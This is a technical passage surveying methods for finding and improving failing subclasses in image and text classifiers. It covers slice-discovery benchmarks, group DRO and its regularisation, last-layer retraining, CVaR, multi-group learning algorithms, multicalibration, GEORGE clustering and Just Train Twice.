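The percentages of correct descriptions may be too high. The comparison sample was the 100 images that CLIP ranked as most typical of the object, and these tended to be easy. For example, the network found the broccoli in 88% of these images but in only 58% of all broccoli images. A description could therefore count as correct just because it led to less typical photographs. Fewer descriptions counted as correct when Johnson and colleagues compared against all images of the object, but their main findings held. Radiologists might do better than students on medical images, because they know which differences matter.

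Johnson and colleagues recommend that users of these tools check a description against new images, including images that might contradict it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for this step that is designed to collect all the cases that fit a description rather than just those a search returned.

In a later human study, reported in *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the new tool with its predecessor on images of bears. All four preferred the new tool on every criterion, including how useful its sets seemed. This study is much less informative because it measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the tool led anyone to a correct description.

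### Failures on single objects

A detector may miss one of 20 cars in a photograph of a street. If a search marks the whole photograph as an error, everything in it becomes associated with failure, including the 19 cars the detector found. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called GESD to test searches that look at each object separately.

Four object detectors and one segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object, processed about 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 kinds of failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster mistaken for a truck. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to these definitions.

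Zhang and colleagues' own method prompts a language model to suggest likely failures, some from the task description alone and others from image captions. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps the descriptions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. On the detection tasks, its precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for a clustering method that had to treat whole images as errors.

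These methods differ in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the benefit of looking at single objects. A more direct comparison used the same models and tested only one description, "faces partially hidden by objects". Precision at 10 was 0.80 for single faces and 0.60 for whole images, a difference of two cases out of ten.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty discussed in this section. The researchers replaced a model's prediction with the correct answer wherever it made an error outside the 42 defined kinds. This removed scattered errors, which can form convincing sets by chance.

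An advantage of descriptions that a language model writes without seeing any errors is that they cannot have been fitted to those errors. In *GH-ESD*, descriptions based on the task description alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62. But testing many descriptions still produces false alarms. *GH-ESD* kept 102 descriptions, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes. If none of HiBug2's combinations were a real failure, testing each one separately at the 5% level would still flag about 180 of them.

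Chance can also affect the method's own check, which uses the steepest rise in errors found across many small windows, some with as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues tried a rank correlation instead, which performed about equally well on the benchmark and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The method's check rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with how well objects fit the subclass. It also left out cars largely hidden by trees, but only because there were too few examples to judge.

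### Testing the cause

Both research teams retrained a model on a discovered set to show that the discovery was useful. In the 2026 X-ray study, one of the weakest groups contained many images showing pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier with group DRO to protect that group, then tested it on 200 images with pacemaker annotations. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. If half of those images show an enlarged heart, the gain is about six more images classified correctly, which could easily be chance.

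Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to give more weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100 with this weighting, and to 28.6 with ordinary retraining on bicycle images. But they used a learning rate five times as high for the weighted version, so the weighting may not explain the difference.

Even a large and reliable gain would not show that pacemakers or hidden bicycles caused the errors, because retraining on these images also changes how the model treats everything else in them. The planted artefacts are better evidence of cause because Bissoto and colleagues added them to the test X-rays at random. X-rays with and without a tag therefore differed in other respects only by chance, so any difference in accuracy larger than chance would produce must come from the tag. To test the effect of real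 pacemakers, researchers would have to edit them out of X-rays and compare the model's answers before and after, as Mansouri did with the backgrounds behind birds.

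## What can training achieve when the subclasses are listed in advance?

Once developers have a list of subclasses and know which training cases belong to each, they can use group DRO to train for the worst one directly. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training cases, the aim is

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Only training requires the group labels. The finished classifier works from the input alone.

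### How group DRO works

The most literal way to pursue this aim is to train on whichever group is currently worst and switch when another group falls behind. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Theirs gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually. Each step of training has four parts:

1. Compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group on a small batch of training cases.
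2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\,\ell_g$.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. Multiplying the weights by $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ and $e^{1.0}\approx2.718$ gives 0.553 and 1.359. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, so the second group's loss counts about two and a half times as much as the first's in the next adjustment. If the losses stayed the same, another step would give 0.14 and 0.86. Developers usually choose a much smaller step size. With $\eta=0.01$, the first step would move the weights only to 0.498 and 0.502.

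The second group's weight keeps rising until that group's loss falls below the first group's, and then the weight starts to fall. Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra calculation changed running time by less than 5% compared with ordinary training.

### Why it needs strong regularisation

When a large network memorises the rare training cases, every group's training loss is close to zero. Group DRO works by reducing the largest of these losses, so it has almost nothing left to reduce, even if the network fails on new cases from a rare group.

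*Regularisation* is any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large network weights, set to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. They also tried early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

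| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
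| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group. A regularised network can't fit every example, and with ERM the rare cases are the ones it gets wrong. Group DRO preserves accuracy on those cases but lowers it slightly elsewhere. On MultiNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ERM.

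Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM when both fit the training data perfectly. Their results on CelebA and MultiNLI match this conclusion, but on Waterbirds group DRO was ahead by 17 points even with the usual settings, so how a network reaches zero training loss can matter too.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy fell more between training and test for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so that training would push the loss lower on small groups. With $C=2$, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy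 from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C=4$ overcompensated and hurt performance on the larger groups.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often during training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM, equal sampling and group DRO in the same way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM, at 64.8% compared with 66.4%. The researchers suggest that it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, whereas group DRO lowers a group's weight once its loss is low.

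Training with fixed subclass weights cannot always match group DRO. If the loss is a convex function of the classifier's parameters, as in logistic regression, some set of fixed weights gives the same classifier as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. A neural network's loss is not convex, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two cases in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

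Developers can also balance the groups by discarding cases until all groups are as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 224 of 4,795 training images, and on CelebA 5,548 of 162,770. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that this method reached worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for ERM on the full data. The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, which probably explains why so few images were enough.

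### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting*, a method that takes even less computation. They train a network with ERM on all the data and then discard its final layer. They compute the features of a small set of other cases in which all groups are equally common, and fit a new final layer to those features by logistic regression, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A penalty pushes the new layer's weights on most features toward zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

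This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each. The method needs group labels only for the balanced set, which the researchers took from the validation data. Reusing training data worked less well, possibly because the network's features for cases it has memorised differ from its features for new ones.

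The Waterbirds result slightly overstates how well deep feature reweighting works, because the method also trained on validation images that group DRO used only to choose settings. The validation set is about a quarter of the size of the training set, but half its waterbirds are on land, so it contains roughly 140 such images compared with 56 in training. CelebA's validation set isn't artificially balanced in this way, and deep feature reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO there too.

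If a new final layer is enough, the network must already have learned the features that distinguish the labels but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on images of the birds from the Waterbirds test set against a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
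|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of images | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row included no birds on the wrong background. The network misclassified most of the worst group in the original test images, but without the misleading background, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

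These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have had good bird features before they saw Waterbirds. To rule that out, the researchers trained other networks from scratch on pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label in training, but the label was supposed to depend on the lower picture. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new final layer could still identify the lower picture from the networks' features when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. It could not reliably identify a car or a truck unless training included some pairs in which the digit and the label disagreed.

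The features therefore often, but not always, contain the missing information. ImageNet networks, for instance, tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

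### What happens to a group left off the list

All these methods protect the groups that developers name. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) consider data divided into two or more groups, one of which is missing from the group DRO objective. They prove that, for at least one choice of the missing group, either the ERM classifier is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for those groups has a higher loss on the missing group than ERM does.

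The proof starts from the fact that ERM has the lowest possible average loss. Any classifier whose group losses differ from ERM's must therefore be worse than ERM on at least one group. The next step is to take the classifier that group DRO would choose with the complete list, and leave out a group on which it is worse than ERM. Training on the shorter list may bring the largest loss among the remaining groups below the best value possible for the complete list. If it does, the missing group's loss must be at least that value, because otherwise every group would be below it. The missing group is therefore still worse off than under ERM. If the largest loss doesn't fall, the classifier for the complete list is also a best solution for the shorter one, and it is already worse than ERM on the missing group. Two special cases complete the proof.

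The theorem shows that a missing group can be harmed, but not that every missing group is. It also has little bearing on the groups that most need protection. The missing group in the main step does worse under group DRO than under ERM even when it is listed, so it can't be the group on which ERM does worst. On benchmarks like Waterbirds, it would usually be one of the common groups.

Gourabathina and colleagues also ran a simulation in which group DRO did harm a rare unlisted group. Five features of each case determined its label, apart from some noise, and two other features were spurious. In the listed groups, the first spurious feature pointed to the wrong label and the second to the right one. In the unlisted group, this was reversed. The simulation used one to four listed groups of 1,000 cases each and an unlisted group of 100 to 300 cases. Accuracy on the unlisted group was 6 to 40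 points lower with group DRO than with ERM.

This test was harsher than most real omissions. The researchers built a direct conflict into the data and gave the unlisted group no weight in group DRO training. With only one listed group, group DRO then amounts to ordinary training with the unlisted cases deleted, and those settings produced drops of 22 to 40 points. In practice, the cases of a hidden subclass usually belong to some listed group and still affect its average loss.

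In the same work, the researchers found large benefits from incomplete lists on real data. On CheXpert, they gave group DRO only the patients' race and measured accuracy on every combination of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ERM. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, they gave group DRO one community at a time and measured accuracy on comments mentioning any of them. Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ERM. The CheXpert gain may have little to do with race, because retraining the final layer with balanced labels and no group information gave 74.6%.

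An inexact list can also work if it contains an attribute close to the one that matters. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with group DRO, but replaced the male label with a lipstick label and added four distracting attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

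### Why no method can protect every subset

Developers could not make up for subclasses missing from the list by requiring good performance on every possible subset of the data. Any imperfect classifier's errors form a subset on which its accuracy is zero. If classifiers were scored on their worst subset, one that is 99% accurate overall would therefore get the same score as one that is 51% accurate, and only a perfect classifier could do better.

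Measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The subset with the highest average loss is simply the single case with the highest loss:

$$\max_{S}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i=\max_i\;\ell_i$$

If a subset can be a single example, training for the worst subset focuses on one case at a time, and the hardest case in a large dataset may well be mislabeled. A useful guarantee has to cover fewer subsets. Developers can ignore subsets below a minimum size or fix a family of groups before training.

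### Every subset above a minimum size

Suppose developers care about any subset that makes up at least a share $p$ of the $n$ training cases. The worst such subset consists of the cases with the highest losses, and its average loss is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(f)=\max_{|S|\,\ge\,pn}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i$$

If nine cases have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 2.0, the average loss is 0.29. With $p=20\%$, the CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 1.05. The average loss of any subclass that makes up at least a share $p$ of the data cannot exceed the CVaR, so reducing the CVaR lowers this limit for all such subclasses without group labels. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues used a related objective in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) to protect groups whose membership nobody had recorded.

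If the loss simply counts errors, the CVaR guarantee only restates the floor on subclass accuracy derived earlier, which depends on overall accuracy alone. Choosing the classifier with the lowest CVaR then never favours one with lower overall accuracy, even if that classifier spreads its errors more evenly over real subclasses. CVaR can change what a network learns only because training uses a graded loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

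Those mistakes may be mislabelled or ambiguous cases with nothing else in common, rather than members of a meaningful subclass. Sagawa and colleagues warn that objectives covering a very broad range of possible test data can produce overly pessimistic models, because the models are trained for implausible worst cases.

Results from Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that CVaR training is unreliable. When the methods had no group information, CVaR beat ERM on the worst group in three of seven datasets, by 3 to 9 points. But it was 18 points worse on MultiNLI and 34 points worse on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The outcome also depended heavily on how they chose the settings. When they chose them using accuracy on known race groups, worst-group accuracy on MIMIC-IV rose from 38.3% to 76.3%, slightly above ERM. But on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, it fell from 88.7% to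 47.5% when they used known age groups.

### A fixed family of overlapping groups

The other way to limit the demand is to choose a family of groups $\mathcal G$ before training. The groups may overlap, and there may be thousands of them. Group DRO would minimise the highest error among these groups, but one very hard group can then allow needlessly high error on the others. If the lowest achievable error is 30% on one group and 1% on another, a classifier with 30% error on both already minimises the worst-group error.

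*Multi-group learning*, which Rothblum and Yona formalised in 2021, compares each group with what is achievable for that group. Let $L(f\mid g)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $f$ on group $g$, and let $\mathcal H$ be a set of reference classifiers, such as all linear ones. The requirement is

$$L(f\mid g)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal H}L(h\mid g)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G$$

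In the example above, the error on the easier group can now be at most 1% plus the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The best reference classifier may differ between groups, so $f$ usually has to combine several of them.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a simple algorithm called PREPEND that builds such a combination as a *decision list*. The list consists of rules of the form "if the case belongs to group $g$, use classifier $h$", and the first rule that applies decides the answer. PREPEND works as follows:

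1. Start with the reference classifier $h_0$ that has the lowest average loss on all the training data.
2. Search for a group $g$ and a classifier $h$ such that $h$ beats the current list on $g$ by at least the tolerance. If there are several, take the pair that exceeds the tolerance by the most.
3. Put the rule for that pair at the top of the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such pair remains.

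For example, suppose 100 X-rays fall into two overlapping groups. Group A contains X-rays taken at the bedside, and group B contains X-rays of patients over 70. There are 40 X-rays only in A, 40 only in B and 20 in both. The tolerance is 5 percentage points. Classifier $h_A$ makes 2 errors on the X-rays only in A and 4 on those in both groups, but does badly outside A. Classifier $h_B$ makes 2 errors on the X-rays only in B and 2 on those in both groups, but does badly outside B.

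| Decision list | Errors, only A | Errors, both | Errors, only B | Error rate on A | Error rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ for everyone | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| $h_B$ for B, otherwise $h_0$ | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| $h_A$ for A, then $h_B$ for B, otherwise $h_0$ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

PREPEND adds the rule for B first because it brings the larger improvement. The rule for A then goes on top and takes over the 20 X-rays that belong to both groups, which raises the error rate on B from 6.7% to 10.0%. That is within 5 points of the best possible, so the algorithm stops. If the rise had exceeded the 5-point tolerance, PREPEND would have added another rule for B.

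Rules can't be added indefinitely, because each one lowers the overall training loss by at least its group's share of the data times the tolerance. If the first classifier has an error rate of 10%, every group makes up at least 5% of the data, and the tolerance is 4 points, then each rule removes at least 0.2 points, so the list can have at most 50 rules.

The guarantee should also hold for new cases, which takes enough training data. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the smallest group, $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $D=\log(|\mathcal G||\mathcal H|/\delta)$. Leaving out constants, the number of training cases that Tosh and Hsu prove to be sufficient is

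$$n\approx\frac{D}{\varepsilon^3\gamma^2}\ \text{ for PREPEND,}\qquad n\approx\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}\ \text{ for a more complex algorithm}$$

Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the amount of data needed by eight for PREPEND and by four for the other algorithm. Halving the frequency of the smallest group multiplies it by four for PREPEND and by two for the other algorithm. For both, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a much longer list of groups needs only slightly more data. The other algorithm's rate is almost as good as the rate for training a separate classifier for a single group known in advance.

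The more complex algorithm treats every pair of a group and a classifier as an expert that makes predictions only for cases in its group. It goes through the training cases one by one, shifting weight towards experts that have done well. The final predictor picks a stage of this process at random, then picks an expert at random according to the weights at that stage. The same X-ray could therefore get different answers at different times, which would be hard to accept in a hospital.

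These formulas describe how the number of cases required grows, rather than how many a particular project needs. With its constants included, the bound for PREPEND exceeds 100 billion cases when the tolerance is 5 points and the smallest group is 5% of the data. Real data may require far fewer. Tosh and Hsu leave open whether either algorithm can run efficiently when there are many groups and classifiers to search.

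Hidden subclasses pose a further difficulty for a decision list, because each new case must be assigned to its groups before the list can make a prediction. The list can use "X-rays without a chest drain" as a group, but not "untreated pneumothoraces", since recognising those is the classifier's task. Most X-rays without a drain show no pneumothorax, so a classifier could achieve a low error rate on that group by labelling them all healthy. Developers would have to choose a loss that penalises a missed pneumothorax much more than a false alarm.

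### Nested groups

PREPEND may have to revisit a group because a new rule can undo part of an earlier one where two groups overlap. Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, avoid this by requiring any two groups to be either separate or nested one inside the other. Dividing patients by race, then by sex and then by age produces such a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, a better classifier for a small group also improves results for every larger group that contains it, without affecting any other group.

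Deng and Hsu's algorithm, MGL-Tree, starts with the largest groups and refines its predictions as it moves to smaller ones. It achieves the better of Tosh and Hsu's two rates with a single decision tree that always gives the same prediction for the same case. Deng and Hsu tested it on twelve US Census datasets, predicting income, employment and health coverage. It was consistently at least as accurate as PREPEND, and it improved on a single classifier for everyone and on classifiers trained separately for each group. Small groups have too few cases to train a good classifier, so they can benefit from one learned on a larger group. Like PREPEND, MGL-Tree needs the list of groups in advance and each case's membership at prediction time. Deng and Hsu suggest that the list could come from an automatic search for failing subclasses.

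### How multicalibration differs

*Multicalibration* also makes a promise about every group in a fixed family, but the promise concerns probabilities rather than errors. Suppose $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of disease and $y$ is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. For every group $g$ and every predicted value $v$, multicalibration requires

$$\mathbb E\big[y\mid f(x)=v,\;x\in g\big]\approx v$$

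Under multicalibration, for example, about 20% of the patients over 70 who get a prediction of 20% should have the disease. A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the share of patients who are ill. A classifier might predict 20% for one half of a group and 0% for the other, when all the sick patients are in the second half and make up 20% of it. It would satisfy multiaccuracy for that group because the average is right, but it would violate multicalibration because the predictions for both halves are wrong.

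Neither multiaccuracy nor multicalibration requires a classifier to tell sick patients from healthy ones. If 10% of the patients in every group are ill, a classifier that predicts 10% for everybody is perfectly multicalibrated, even though it gives sick and healthy patients the same prediction. It would fail the requirement of multi-group learning if any reference classifier did clearly better on some group. Tosh and Hsu note that multiaccuracy on a suitably chosen family of groups does limit each group's error, but the limit is useful only for groups where some reference classifier makes few errors.

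## Can training protect subclasses that nobody has labelled?

When training cases have no subclass labels, developers can estimate the labels and train on the estimates. They can do this by clustering the cases by their features, or by assuming that the neglected cases are the ones an ordinary network gets wrong.

### GEORGE: clusters in place of labels

Sohoni and colleagues took the clustering approach in a method called GEORGE, which has five steps:

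1. Train a network with ERM on the superclass labels, and compute its features for every training case.
2. Reduce each feature vector to one or two numbers.
3. Divide the cases of each superclass into clusters.
4. Split the clusters further to catch small ones.
5. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version that does best on its worst cluster in the validation data.

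For step 2, the researchers used either UMAP, an algorithm that places similar cases close together in two dimensions, or a number they call the *loss component*, which measures how far a case lies on the right or wrong side of the network's decision boundary. Cases from a failing subclass tend to lie further towards the wrong side, so the loss component can separate them from the rest.

Step 3 fits a mixture of bell curves, much as Domino does, and has to choose the number of clusters $k$. GEORGE tries every value from 2 to 10 and compares them by *silhouette score*. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from case $i$ to the other cases in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the cases in the nearest other cluster. The score of the case is

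$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

A case with $a_i=1$ and $b_i=4$ scores 0.75, and a case halfway between two clusters scores 0. GEORGE picks the $k$ with the highest average score.

Ordinary clustering often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, and a rare, failing subclass is likely to form a cluster like this. Step 4 therefore splits each cluster into five parts. A part becomes a separate cluster if it isn't too small and separating it raises the silhouette score of its cases. GEORGE skips this step when it clusters on the loss component alone.

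Using too many clusters can reduce worst-subclass accuracy below that of ERM. When the researchers fixed the number of clusters per superclass, $k$, on U-MNIST, worst-subclass accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters, the true number of digits in each superclass. It was 95.0% with two clusters and 90.8% with 100, compared with 93.9% for ERM.

### What the theorem assumes

Sohoni and colleagues also proved that, under strong assumptions, estimated subclasses can be almost as good as true labels. The proof doesn't require anyone to identify the subclass of each individual case. To estimate the average loss on subclass $c$, it takes every case in the superclass and multiplies its loss by

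$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid z=c)}{p(x\mid y)}=\frac{\Pr(z=c\mid x,y)}{\Pr(z=c\mid y)}$$

If a subclass makes up 10% of its superclass and an image has a 50% chance of belonging to it, that image gets a weight of 5. In expectation, the average weighted loss over the superclass equals the subclass's true average loss.

The weights depend on probabilities that developers have to estimate from the data. The theorem gives conditions under which they can do this well enough:

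- In some feature space, each subclass follows its own Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), different from that of every other subclass.
- The developers have access to that feature space.
- They estimate the distributions with a particular algorithm for Gaussian mixtures, and give each case a probability of belonging to each subclass.
- The loss and the classifier are Lipschitz, which means that a small change in their input can't produce an arbitrarily large change in their output, and the classifier's parameters are bounded.

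With high probability, the worst-subclass loss is then within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best achievable, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Group DRO with true labels has the same rate, so quadrupling the data halves the bound on the excess loss in both cases.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A trained network's features only approximate the ideal feature space, and on U-MNIST a network without convolutional layers separated the digits poorly. The experiments also assigned each case to a single cluster instead of using probabilities. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the approach to work when the features are good, but it doesn't cover the networks used in the experiments.

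### Results against ERM and true labels

The table gives accuracy on the worst subclass for every dataset except ISIC, the collection of skin-lesion photographs. For ISIC, it gives the AUC for telling malignant lesions from one kind of benign lesion.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
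| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, benign without a coloured patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, benign but needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The ERM accuracies are lower than those quoted earlier from the same work because, for the earlier figures, the researchers used true subclass labels to decide when to stop training. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are much larger than the variation between training runs, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA.

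Sohoni and colleagues report that GEORGE reduced worst-subclass error by an average of 22% in relative terms. The reduction was 35% on Waterbirds, 30% on U-MNIST, 22% on CelebA and 1% on the biopsied ISIC lesions. Training with true subclass labels reduced the error by 51% on average.

The other, a gain of "up to 22 percentage points", comes from a separate Waterbirds experiment. For the table, the researchers gave the rare birds in the validation set less weight, to match their share of the training set. Without that adjustment, worst-subclass accuracy was 60.7% with ERM and 83.3% with GEORGE. The rare birds then counted for more in the validation clusters, so accuracy on the worst cluster was a better guide to which version of the network to keep. When true subclass labels guided that choice for both methods, ERM reached 68.8% and GEORGE 83.8%, so about 15 points of the gain came from the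 training itself.

The clusters may account for little of the 13-point gain on CelebA. The researchers also ran group DRO with the two superclasses as groups, and with random groups of the same sizes as the true subclasses. GEORGE did poorly compared with these controls. Only 15% of the training faces are blond, so giving blond faces more weight probably helps blond men even when they are grouped with blond women.

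On CelebA, worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3% when the researchers clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. That was close to the 89.3% achieved with true subclass labels. But BiT features did worse than the classifier's own features on the other three datasets, and on U-MNIST the 8s never formed a separate cluster. The BiT clusters also had lower silhouette scores than the ordinary ones, even on CelebA, so developers who relied on that score would have rejected the features that worked best there. They would have needed some subclass labels to discover the mistake.

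### How an imprecise cluster can help

Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that best matched each failing subclass. *Precision* is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and *recall* is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. The last column gives precision divided by the subclass's share of its superclass, which is how many times as common the subclass is in the cluster as in the whole superclass.

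| Subclass | Share of superclass | Precision | Recall | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 (in 80% of runs) | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 45 times |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 3.8 times |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 6.6 times |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 2.3 times |
| Blond men, BiT features | 6% | 93% | 68% | 16 times |

With the ordinary features, the cluster that contained most of the blond men also contained many blond women and covered about 38% of all blond faces. Group DRO can only give more weight to a cluster as a whole. If this cluster received all the weight on blond faces, men would get 14% of that weight instead of 6%, a modest improvement. Giving the women in the cluster more weight does little harm, because their labels are also correct. Many of their faces also had high loss under the ERM network, since the clustering used the loss component.

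The same dilution limits the benefit. The BiT cluster left out a third of the blond men but contained almost nobody else, so group DRO could raise the weight of the blond men in it far more than it could with a diluted cluster.

Imprecise clusters also make a failure look smaller. The ERM network's accuracy on CelebA was 56.7% on the worst cluster, compared with 40.3% on blond men. On Waterbirds, it was 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst subclass. On U-MNIST, however, the worst cluster had lower accuracy than the worst digit, because clustering often separated 7s written with a crossbar from other 7s, and accuracy on the crossed 7s was below 90%.

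### What the clusters revealed about skin lesions

GEORGE didn't improve the ISIC classifier, but its clusters exposed a problem that the overall AUC of 0.957 had hidden. They almost perfectly separated the benign lesions with a coloured patch, which are easy to classify, from those without one. All the patches came from one study of moles in children.

In 70% of the runs, the lesions without a patch also split into two clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The dataset's labels did not distinguish the biopsied lesions, and the researchers identified them afterwards from the image records. Clinicians had found these lesions harder to diagnose, and the network also performed worse on them, with an AUC of 0.875.

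True subclass labels didn't help either. Group DRO used them to train directly for the lesions without a patch, but the training loss on those lesions didn't fall significantly. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify, or that the network lacks the capacity to classify them. A hospital could still use the clusters to set safer thresholds.

### Treating errors as the neglected group

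The loss component already comes close to a simpler idea, because clustering on it mostly picks out the cases that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dispensed with clusters altogether. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

1. Train an identification network with ERM, but stop it early.
2. Collect the training cases that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
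3. Build a new training set in which every case in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other case appears once.
4. Train the final network on this set with ERM.

The final network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Suppose the identification network for Waterbirds uses only the background. It misclassifies the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which together make up 5% of the original training set. With $\lambda=20$, they make up 51% of the new training set, and the background no longer predicts the label.

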